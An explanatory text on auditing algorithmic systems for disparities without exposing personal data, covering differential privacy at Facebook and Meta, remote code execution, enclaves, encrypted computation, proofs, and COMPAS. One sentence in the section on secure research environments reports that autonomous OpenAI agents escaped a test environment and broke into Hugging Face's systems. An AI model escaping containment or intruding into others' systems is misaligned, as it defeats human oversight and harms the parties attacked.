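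Facebook's noise protected single actions, such as one person's click on one link, so a person who clicked on thousands of links got less protection than someone who clicked on two. The company set the noise so that 99% of users had a guarantee of ε = 0.41 for all their actions of one type combined. For all types of action combined, 96.6% of users had a guarantee of ε = 1.69. Kifer and colleagues call this a "principled compromise" and say that a guarantee for each whole person would be substantially better. Four of the five were paid advisers to Facebook and the fifth had worked there, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

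Researchers analyzing the data had to allow for the added noise. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, Evans and King warn that ignoring it can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its apparent direction. They wrote free software that corrects the estimates and reports suitably wider margins of error.

Facebook also left negative click counts in the data, which was the right choice because replacing them with zero biases the totals upward. In the lending example at ε = 0.5, that replacement would add an average of one false refusal to each empty cell.

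### The missing half of American users

In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's American users because Facebook had accidentally left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when its figures didn't match those in a separate Facebook report on widely viewed content.

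There is no evidence that noise hid this error. Noise averages out over large totals and could not explain an error affecting half the users in the country. But researchers could attribute smaller discrepancies to noise, and releasing only totals prevents them from checking with volunteers whether their own activity is in the file, as they could with individual-level records. An auditor who receives only totals should compare the size of each group with an outside figure. At ε = 0.5, the absence of 1,000 people from group B would be obvious, but the absence of 5 from a subgroup of 40 could easily pass for noise.

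The omission modestly inflated one published estimate of fake news's share of clicks, which made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) found that the share was 10% in the original dataset and 7% in the corrected one.

Leaving out rarely shared links distorted the figures more than the noise did. The dataset included only links with more than about 100 public shares, and fake news gets more public shares per view than other links do. Fake news made up only 2.5% of a representative sample of clicks from Facebook, so the cutoff nearly tripled its apparent share. Correcting for noise would not have fixed this. An auditor should ask what an operator has left out as well as how much noise it has added.

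### Meta's measurement of advert delivery by race

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has also used differential privacy to measure a disparity directly. In 2022, the US government alleged that Meta's delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* summarises the settlement, in which Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see an advert with those eligible to see it, and adjusts Meta's automatic bids to make the two groups more similar. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit adverts.

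The settlement measures each gap as a "variance", which here does not have its usual statistical meaning:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of the eligible audience's views − share of this advert's views|

The first share is based on eligible users' views of any advert over the previous 30 days. If women account for 50% of those views but 60% of the views of one housing advert, the variance by sex is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Users state their own sex, while Meta estimates their race using BISG and adds noise to the totals for each race.

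Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checks every four months whether enough adverts fall below limits of 5% and 10%. It receives totals for each advert, not records of individual users. To see what the noise was doing, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) compared results for invented users and adverts with and without noise:

| | Without noise | With noise, average of 30 runs |
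|---|---|---|
| Average variance by race | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Adverts within the 5% limit | 54.2% | 32.9% |
| Adverts within the 10% limit | 96.0% | 85.3% |

The noise made Meta's results look worse because variance cannot fall below zero. If an advert reaches every race in almost exactly the right proportions, noise can only increase its variance. The effect was especially large at the 5% limit because nearly a third of the invented adverts were within one percentage point of it. The result for a single advert could be almost meaningless. One advert had a variance of 2.9% in one run and 26.3% in another, with the same audience.

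Noise can also help Meta in two ways, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). First, if many adverts are just above a limit and few are just below it, noise will move more adverts under the limit than over it, though Guidehouse found the opposite pattern in the real data. Second, Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which can lower the measured variance of adverts with few views. Guidehouse accepted this as reasonable, but an auditor should prefer Facebook's earlier choice of leaving negative counts in.

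Between May and August 2024, 64.0% of housing adverts with at least 300 views were within the 5% limit for race, against a target of 56.8%. Meta probably did meet the target, since the noise tends to make its results look worse and Guidehouse found that the other measurement problems could not account for the margin.

It shows less about whether people got fairer access to housing. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that the target counts views, so Meta could improve its score by showing an advert repeatedly to the same people. They bought pairs of identical adverts and ran one of each pair with the system and the other without it. The system reduced the variance, but the adverts run with it reached fewer people for the same money.

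They also criticise the review itself. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had calculated them from Meta's own totals and had little means of checking those totals. The noise makes checking them harder still. Buying test adverts requires no access to personal data held by Meta, so it can supplement the noisy totals. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight of the system would run until 27 June 2026.

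### How many more people a private audit needs

A platform could also let outsiders test its ranking system, adding noise to the results it returns. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes a way to do this for job adverts. The auditor recruits users whose group and qualifications it knows, then sends the platform the list with a trial advert. The platform scores how relevant the advert is to each user, counts how many users in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise to the counts and returns them. The auditor then compares the counts for qualified people in different groups, without seeing any individual's score or the platform's code.

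They calculate how many qualified people the auditor needs from each group to check that no gap exceeds α:

without noise: n ≥ (2 ÷ α²) × ln(2 × groups × scores ÷ q)

with noise: n ≥ (8 ÷ α²) × ln(3 × groups × scores ÷ q)

Here q is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. With two groups, 100 possible scores, α = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. The increase is about fourfold for typical values and never more than 6.34-fold, if ε is greater than α/2.

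This is encouraging, but the fourfold figure is a poor measure of how much larger a sample privacy requires. It arises mostly because the proof splits the permitted error equally between chance and noise, and halving the room for chance error quadruples the sample, however small the noise is. At ε = 0.5, noise would change the share of 1,879 people who received a given score by only about 0.15 percentage points, while the permitted gap is 20 points.

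The formulas are also very conservative. For a yes-or-no decision and a permitted gap of 4 points, the second formula requires about 27,400 people per group. Group B has only 2,000, but the direct calculation above shows that the lender's 4-point gap is still clearly detectable at ε = 0.5. If an operator cites the formula as proof that an audit is impossible, the auditor should respond with a calculation for the actual data.

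The proposal has a larger practical obstacle, which is that a platform has to agree to build the interface.

### When private training creates a disparity

Noise in published statistics can hide a disparity without changing how the system treats anyone. Training a model with differential privacy, however, can change how the system treats people. The usual method, DPSGD, limits how much each training example can change the model, then adds noise to the changes. This makes it harder to work out from the finished model whose data it was trained on.

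DPSGD limits how much each training example can change the model. This affects unusual examples the most, because they would normally change it the most. Many of them come from groups with little training data. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that DPSGD reduced accuracy more for such groups. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that the problem came largely from reusing settings chosen for training without differential privacy, and that choosing new settings for DPSGD could avoid it.

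In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. With the old settings, private training widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. The new settings improved overall accuracy on all six, but fully removed the extra gap on only one of those four, a dataset on reoffending. They didn't narrow it at all on the two image datasets.

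The results also depended on the measure. On an income dataset, private training widened the gap in accuracy between men and women but not the gap in how well the model ranked them. New settings are worth trying, but they don't guarantee a fair result, and testing them on private data reveals a little about the people in it. An auditor should ask whether the operator trained its model this way and, if so, compare error rates using several measures.

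### Who chooses ε

Usually the operator does. OpenDP, which keeps a registry of real uses, notes that there are few guidelines and that a reasonable value depends on the context. Desfontaines' list shows how widely the choices vary:

| Release | ε | What the guarantee protects |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's US broadband data | 0.2 | A user |
| Wikipedia page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | One user's activity on one day |
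| LinkedIn's system for estimating race | 4.5 | A user |
| Israel's register of births in 2014 | 9.98 | A birth |

The last column matters as much as the number, because someone who reads Wikipedia every day for a month gets 30 separate daily guarantees, which together are much weaker than a single guarantee of 0.72 for the whole month.

An operator with a disparity to hide has a reason to choose a very small ε, and can present the choice as concern for privacy. The auditor can respond with the precision that the question requires. For a count of people in a group of known size:

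smallest workable ε = √2 ÷ (group size × tolerable noise in the rate)

If the auditor can tolerate a standard deviation of 0.25 points for group B, ε must be at least 1.414 ÷ (2,000 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.28. For the subgroup of 40, even a tolerance of 2.5 points requires an ε of about 1.4. The two sides can then discuss whether the subgroup finding is worth the additional risk to those 40 people. Meta's settlement with the Justice Department is a precedent for making this choice jointly, because the two parties wrote the noise settings into their agreement on compliance targets.

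An auditor can point an operator to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which the American standards agency NIST published in 2025. The operator should state the total ε, what the guarantee protects, the type of noise, and any rounding or removal of negative counts. It has no good privacy reason to keep these details secret. Kifer and colleagues explain that a correctly built system stays secure even if its source code is public, and that analysts need to know about the noise to correct for it. An auditor also cannot confirm the guarantee from the published numbers alone, because testing can expose a faulty system, but proving that a system is sound takes a mathematical argument and a review of the code.

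### Whether a noisy release is anonymous in law

The GDPR sets no value of ε below which data count as anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the test is still whether anyone could reasonably identify a person, and a small total ε that covers each person's whole record is strong evidence that they could not. The lender's refusal counts at ε = 0.5 should pass easily. An ε of 34.9 proves very little by itself, and a guarantee for single clicks does not settle how much the data reveal about the most active users. In either case, the operator would need other evidence, such as the size of the groups and the results of attempts to identify people.

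Even if the published totals are anonymous, the operator calculates them from personal data, so it still needs a legal basis and, for ethnicity, an Article 9 exception.

According to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), the ethics committee of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona concluded that Facebook's links dataset was anonymous under the GDPR. The committee's opinion does not bind regulators or courts, but it could help a researcher whose own university is hesitating. Meta's contract still prohibited the study's researchers from sharing the data with anyone else, and a journal that wanted to verify their findings would have had to apply for access itself.

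## Analysing records without handing them over

Noisy totals work well for a few questions that the auditor has chosen in advance. Finding out why a gap exists usually takes many more, and an auditor can sometimes ask them of the original records without receiving a copy. The four main arrangements differ in whom each side has to trust:

| Arrangement | Who has to be trustworthy | What the auditor sees | How it can fail |
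|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | The researchers and whoever runs the environment | Pseudonymised rows, on a screen | A researcher leaks a row, or the host obstructs the work |
| Remote execution | The operator or, with a hardware enclave, the maker of the processor | Invented sample rows and approved results | The operator rejects a question, or an attacker breaks into the enclave |
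| Multi-party computation | Parties that could combine their keys | Agreed totals | The parties collude, or one enters false values |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever supplied the data | Whether a stated claim is true | The claim is true only of unrepresentative data |

Under all four, as with noisy totals, the operator still needs a legal ground for processing the records.

### Secure research environments

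National statistical offices have long given researchers access to confidential records this way. In Britain, the statistical authorities accredit researchers and approve each project, and staff check the results before releasing them. If a lender's records were in such a system, the auditor would log in to a remote desktop with no internet access, open a pseudonymised file and run any comparison the project allowed. Exploring the data does not use up a privacy budget, because staff check only what the auditor takes out.

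If the auditor wants to take out a table of refusals by group and district, a checker would probably block a cell based on three applicants. The checker would probably also block the largest loan in each group, since that figure belongs to one person. To prevent differencing attacks, the checker also has to compare the table with everything the project has already taken out. Software can check cell sizes, but finding tables that together reveal someone takes judgement, so the process is slow.

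This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the auditor sees the rows. An auditor who notices that one branch's refusals stop in June, or that nobody over 55 appears, can ask why. But the auditor can also remember or photograph a row. Accreditation and penalties make this less likely but can't prevent it.

How freely outsiders can analyse records depends largely on who runs the environment they work in. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, points out that working on an operator's premises restricts who can do an audit and when. It also leaves the auditor bound by the operator's policies and dependent on its computing resources. Goyal and colleagues describe an extreme case from a different kind of investigation. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into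 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. A statistical office or a health data access body has less reason to impose such terms.

### Sending code to the data

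Remote execution lets an auditor run code on a company's data without entering its system. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops free software for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The company loaded its data onto a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to help them write their code. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of what it would measure. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data, and the researchers received only the results.

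Code that works on mock data can give wrong results on real data without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender's mock file marks every refusal as "refused", but in the real file 100 of group B's 280 refusals have an older label, "declined". Code that counts only "refused" would return 180 refusals among 2,000 people, or 9%, and group B would seem to do better than group A. Anyone looking at the rows would soon spot the second label. A remote auditor should therefore start by asking which values each column contains and how often each occurs.

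The Dailymotion study was part of the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. One of its aims is to find out whether recommendation systems lead people towards extremist content. In the initiative's first phase, which ended in November 2023, four outside researchers queried logs at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. (Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter.)

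LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, whose software added noise to the answers. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session. LinkedIn set the privacy budgets.

The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm distributed content more evenly. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries.

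None of these published findings compares groups by a protected attribute. An auditor cannot tell from the concentration of recommendations whether women and men see the same jobs. But the pilots show that outsiders can analyse a large platform's logs remotely. The same tools could measure a disparity if the platform held the attribute and approved the question.

The need for the operator's approval is the main obstacle. Beers and Toner note that the operator could reject any question in deployments so far, and they suggest legislation for important research that operators would rather decline. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could provide this for the largest platforms if a Digital Services Coordinator chose remote execution as the means of access and specified the analyses in its request.

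OpenMined also says that the pilots removed legal liability from the researchers, since they never saw the underlying data directly. That is too optimistic for Europe, where the EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing personal data it cannot access. An auditor who chooses the question and writes the code should still establish a legal ground first.

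### Hardware enclaves

In ordinary remote execution, the auditor has to trust that the operator ran the submitted code. A hardware enclave can provide evidence that it did. The processor keeps the code and data in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it ran.

OpenMined tested this with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's internal values. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. The model, GPT-2 from 2019, and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without risking real secrets. Beers and Toner say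 that using the method on the largest models will take significant engineering work.

An enclave is useful for an outcome audit because both sides can contribute confidential data. A charity might have a list of 3,000 people who applied to a lender, with their ethnicities, but be unwilling to give it to the lender. An enclave could match the list to the lender's decisions and release only the number of applications and refusals in each ethnic group.

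In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, including keys that sign attestations. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to obtain such keys from newer processors by attaching equipment to the computer's memory. Anyone with a signing key can forge an attestation for code that never ran. Physical attacks are especially concerning in an audit because the operator may own the machine and have a motive to falsify the result. It is safer to put the machine in a data centre that neither side controls.

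### LinkedIn's encrypted measurements

Multi-party computation doesn't need a protected machine, because each party encrypts its data before sharing it. LinkedIn uses a two-party version to test its AI systems for differences by race. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race, and they may differ from the rest. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of bias right, but found its size hard to estimate. LinkedIn therefore combines the stated races with estimates from BISG.

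Two teams take part. The responsible AI team has members' IDs and the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups. The product team has members' IDs and results from the system under test, such as whether it wrongly flagged someone. They proceed as follows:

1. The responsible AI team encrypts its IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its readable copy.
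2. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own IDs and results in encrypted form.
3. The responsible AI team adds its layer to the product team's IDs. The order of the layers makes no difference, so each member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables. The team joins the tables on these IDs and then deletes them.
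4. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities and uses them to weight the encrypted results. The encryption method lets it multiply an encrypted number by a known one, and add encrypted numbers together, without decrypting anything.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides one by the other to get a rate for each racial group.

Here is the calculation for one group and three members:

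| | Probability of belonging to the group | Outcome | Probability × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second member | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third member | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.6 | | 1.4 |

rate for the group = 1.4 ÷ 1.6 = 0.875

The same people also count towards the other groups. If there were only one other group, its probabilities would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, and its rate would be 0.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.43.

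The encryption works on whole numbers, so the team would use 9, 2 and 5 as weights and get totals of 14 and 16. It would then multiply both totals by the same secret number before sending them for decryption. If that number were 7, the product team would see 98 and 112, which give the same rate of 0.875 but conceal the original totals.

### What LinkedIn found

Osoba and colleagues report test results for two ranking systems. The first ranks members. In the top six positions, it showed no sign of placing Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high relative to others nearby. The second recommends items to members. It showed no statistically significant differences among the six racial groups in how well it put relevant items first.

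The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the test reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. If the lender refused 10% of group A and 12% of group B, the 95% intervals would run from 9.3% to 10.7% and from 10.6% to 13.4%. They overlap slightly, but the interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, which excludes zero. LinkedIn's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates.

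All six groups also scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, which suggests that the sample was unusual. The most likely cause is that LinkedIn had to exclude people outside the United States and residents of some states because of local privacy laws. The comparison may still be valid for the members who remained, but it may not apply to those it excluded.

The system was expensive to build, and testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software run by a single party. Many errors appeared only when the two sides exchanged data, and encryption made wrong results hard to spot. The researchers checked the most complicated measure on invented data with known answers, and the results were correct to within 0.0003.

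LinkedIn's system shows that a large company can measure racial disparities without giving any one team a readable file of members' identities, races and results. But both parties are LinkedIn teams, and the company chooses which systems to test and what to publish, so this arrangement isn't outside oversight.

### Bringing in other organisations

An outside organisation could take the responsible AI team's place if it held suitable data. Suppose a national statistical office knows the ethnicity of the lender's 10,000 applicants. The probabilities would then all be one or zero, and the calculation would give refusal rates of exactly 10% and 14%. The lender would not learn anyone's ethnicity, and the office would not learn anyone's result. They would need a common identifier to match their records, and each would need its own legal ground and an exception for the ethnicity data.

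Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures racial differences in how often hosts accept bookings. According to Osoba and colleagues, a third party estimates race and an outside organisation helps with the computation. Airbnb protects guests with k-anonymity and p-sensitivity rather than by adding noise. With k-anonymity alone, if everyone in a group with the same characteristics were Black, anyone who knew that a guest was in that group would learn the guest's race. P-sensitivity addresses this by requiring each group to contain at least p different values for race. Involving outsiders makes it harder for any one organisation to link race to a particular guest, but it does not prove that Airbnb's booking records are complete.

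The Boston Women's Workforce Council is a closer model for cooperation between separate organisations. It uses multi-party computation to measure wage gaps by gender and race without requiring any participant to reveal private information, according to *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026).

If no organisation has recorded the attribute, someone has to ask people for it. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in Europe about contributing data to check hiring systems for bias. In the method they consider, a third party uses a random number to split each answer into two parts and gives one part to the employer. If 1 stands for "woman" and the random number is 37, the parts are 1 + 37 = 38 and 1 − 37 = −36. Their average is 1, but neither part reveals the answer on its own. The third party in this version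 sees the answer before splitting it, so people still have to trust it to delete the original. Splitting the answer on the person's own device would avoid this.

When asked directly what mattered to them, participants put privacy first, including what information the audit would collect and how it would protect it. When they chose between specific schemes, the audit's purpose and the payment influenced them more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies, and preferred splitting the data between organisations to anonymisation alone. Surprisingly, they were more willing to take part when a scheme involved collecting more data or using them in more ways. He and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the extra data would contribute more to fairness.

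The survey is encouraging, but its choices were hypothetical. It cannot show how many applicants would disclose their ethnicity after a real rejection, or whether those who did would resemble those who did not.

### Proofs about hidden data

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from its records and model. If the operator later changes even one record, the code will no longer match. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the auditor then specifies a calculation, and the operator returns the answer with a proof that it comes from the committed data and model. The operator can also prove that it trained the model on those data, but the method reveals the model's architecture.

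The lender could use such a proof to show that its refusal gap is below 5 points, but the auditor would not learn whether the gap was 4 points or zero, or whether it came from one branch. Proofs are therefore better suited to checking compliance with a fixed limit than to finding the cause of a disparity.

These proofs also take a lot of computing, especially if the operator has to prove each of the model's decisions separately. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving individual decisions by using the model's hidden weights and general statistics about the two groups. The statistics describe how far the groups' averages differ on each input, such as income, and how far individuals can be from their group's average. The method uses the weights and statistics to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the model's results for the two groups. The researchers produced a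 proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which they estimate was about 10,000 times as fast as existing schemes.

The result applies only to groups that match the statistics, and loan applicants may not match census figures. The proof also covers only the model, so it would not reveal a disparity introduced by staff, such as the analysts who chose shortlists in Barcelona.

### Correct calculations on false records

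All four arrangements can give a correct answer from a misleading file. Suppose the lender deletes 80 of the refused applicants in group B before the audit. The file would then show 200 refusals among 1,920 people, or 10.4%, and the gap would shrink from 4 points to 0.4. An enclave would still confirm that the approved code ran, and a zero-knowledge proof would still confirm that the gap was below 1 point. In LinkedIn's system, the product team decides which results count as errors before it encrypts them, so the other team cannot check those decisions.

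Privacy protections make the fraud harder to detect because they hide the details that would expose it. In a secure environment, an auditor might notice a gap in the application numbers, but in the other arrangements the auditor normally sees no rows, and noise could explain a small mismatch in the totals. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine cryptographic schemes for certifying models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to a dishonest operator. It recommends using fresh audit data that are independent of the model.

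The easiest check is to find people whose records the operator should have included. If the lender deleted 80 of the 280 refused applicants at random, a random sample of ten from the 280 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one deleted applicant. With the sampled applicants' permission, whoever hosts the data could look for their records and compare them with their refusal letters. Even one missing volunteer would justify a closer look, but the chance of finding one could be lower in practice because volunteers are not a random sample and the lender might delete people who seem unlikely to complain.

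### Fixing the evidence when the decision is made

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) has each person seal a record at the time of the decision, instead of trying to detect deletions afterwards. The lender first commits to its model. When someone applies, their device sends the auditor a code calculated from the application and the decision, which reveals neither. Later, the lender commits to its records and proves that the gap between groups in those records is within a publicly agreed limit. The auditor then chooses a random sample from each group, and the lender must prove that each sampled record matches the applicant's code and that the committed model produced the decision.

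If d is the difference between the true gap and the gap in the lender's records, and n is the number of records checked in each group, then:

probability of catching the lender ≥ 1 − (1 − d ÷ 2)ⁿ

The lender would need d = 0.04 to hide the entire 4-point gap. Checking 228 records in each group would catch this with at least 99% probability. Catching smaller distortions requires checking more records. Franzese and colleagues checked 7,600 records in total in their tests, which left about a 5 in a billion chance of missing a one-point distortion. The method added about a quarter of a second to each application, and the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a simple model.

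This is a strong remedy, but it has to be in place before people apply, so it cannot verify old records. It also works only if applicants give accurate information about themselves and the lender can't invent applicants. Adding 800 invented approvals to group B would lower its refusal rate from 14% to 10% and eliminate the gap. An independent identity check would make it harder to invent applicants, but it would give another organisation a list of the real ones.

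Auditors can also avoid using the operator's records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several auditors, such as hospitals or employers, test a model on their own cases. The auditors share only the number of cases and favourable decisions in each group, then add up the counts. This is more reliable than averaging the gaps each auditor finds between groups, because an auditor may have very few people from one group.

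Here an auditor secretly working for the operator could send false counts. In one test with 22 auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make an unfair model look fair. The proposed defence limits how many cases each auditor can submit per round and gives less weight to auditors whose counts don't fit their earlier ones. With this defence, a moderately or very unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness limit were harder to judge correctly.

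The defence assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the operator can't recognise audit queries. The method measures the model's decisions on the auditors' cases, which may differ from the operator's decisions on its own applicants. A large difference between the two would be a reason to demand access to the operator's records.

### Checking a company's study of its own chatbot

Companies that run chatbots can study conversations that few outsiders see. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), for example, examined whether ChatGPT's answers changed with a user's name, comparing names associated with different genders and races. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to look for patterns across real requests, so they could see the trends without seeing the conversations. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the name-related differences reflected a harmful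 stereotype. Human raters agreed with the model's judgements about gender more than 90% of the time, but less often about race.

Changing only the name compares answers to realistic requests that are otherwise identical, so it cannot show whether women and men get equally good answers to the different questions they ask. If ChatGPT refused too many questions about pregnancy, for example, the problem would mostly affect women, but ChatGPT might refuse just as often whichever name was used.

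Errors by the judging model matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 0.1% of answer pairs contain a harmful stereotype, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pairs. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, and around nine in ten flagged pairs would be harmless. If the model instead missed most stereotypes about one group, the chatbot would look fairer to that group than it was.

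Operators can also reduce how much data they collect for such studies. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* describes how Apple used differentially private federated statistics to check a new feature for bias after releasing it. In this approach, users' devices calculate results from local data, and the company receives statistics with added noise. This protects users, but an outsider would have even less material for checking the company's conclusions.

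To verify a study like OpenAI's, an outsider would need evidence on four points:

| Possible problem | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The company left out some conversations | A commitment to the full set, followed by a random sample that the outsider chooses |
| The judging model made mistakes | Its instructions, and human ratings of both flagged and unflagged answers |
| The company tested a different chatbot from the one people use | Proof of which version ran, and test questions from ordinary accounts |
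| Names are a poor guide to gender or race | A group of users who have stated their own |

An outsider can do much of this analysis without receiving the conversations. Beers and Toner say that the simple arrangement from the Dailymotion pilot could also be used to study how a chatbot behaves in real use. An outside auditor could submit its own judging model to run on a random sample of conversations, and receive only counts by type of request and group. If the auditor's model and the company's gave different results, people would have to read some of the conversations to find out which was correct.

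The raters could begin with conversations that users have agreed to share. Those users may hold back their most personal conversations, so the raters would also need a sample from the company's logs. Trained raters could read that sample in a secure environment after software had removed names and other identifying details. A rater who knows nothing about the user may miss why an answer was unfair, but each detail left in makes the user easier to recognise.

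## Getting outcome data where researchers have no right to it

Article 40 does not cover most systems that decide on loans, benefits, bail and jobs, and laws that require outside checks rarely help researchers. Zaccour and colleagues note that audit requirements typically target online platforms rather than public services. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies check certain high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues describe these bodies as independent organisations that member states designate to examine a developer's documentation and procedures. Universities, newspapers and charities have no part in that process.

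Auditors have still obtained outcome data in several ways:

| Route | Who can use it | What the auditor got in the main case below |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Anyone, if the law opens the records | Names, birth dates, race, risk scores and criminal histories |
| Equality body's investigation | A body with a legal mandate | Access to individual records inside the agency's systems |
| Cooperation by an agency | An auditor the agency accepts | Totals by origin from the national statistics office |
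| Journalists' requests | Anyone, subject to exemptions | A model, its code and pseudonymised training data |
| Pooled personal copies | The people in the records | Each volunteer's own history |

### Public records: ProPublica and COMPAS

Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The tool scores each person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the newsroom chose the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, 11,757 of them before trial.

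To find out who reoffended, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. It took each person's race from the sheriff's classifications. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors caused by wrongly entered names or birth dates.

ProPublica counted someone as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. It treated medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending:

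| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but rated medium or high risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated medium or high risk, and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended it using measures like the one in the third row, by which a given rating means roughly the same thing for both groups.

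Both sets of figures can be right. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score generally cannot satisfy several popular definitions of fairness at once when the groups reoffend at different rates. For a yes-or-no prediction, the measures are linked by this formula:

share wrongly flagged = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

In ProPublica's table, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups, 61% of the people the tool flagged reoffended and the tool missed 37% of reoffenders. It would still wrongly flag 43% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 26% of white defendants who did not.

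The different reoffending rates therefore account for most of the gap in wrongful flags, but they don't settle whether the gap is acceptable. A judge wants to know what a score predicts, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. The reoffending rates also depend on whom the police arrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the apparent difference in reoffending is a difference in policing.

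*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also mistakenly applied its two-year follow-up requirement only to people who did not reoffend. It therefore kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The rates of wrongful flags and missed reoffenders hardly changed, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

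Outsiders could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data in *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, which contains a database of defendants' criminal histories, time in jail, demographics and risk scores. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to study Hispanic defendants, whom the original analysis had largely overlooked, and found evidence of disparate impact.

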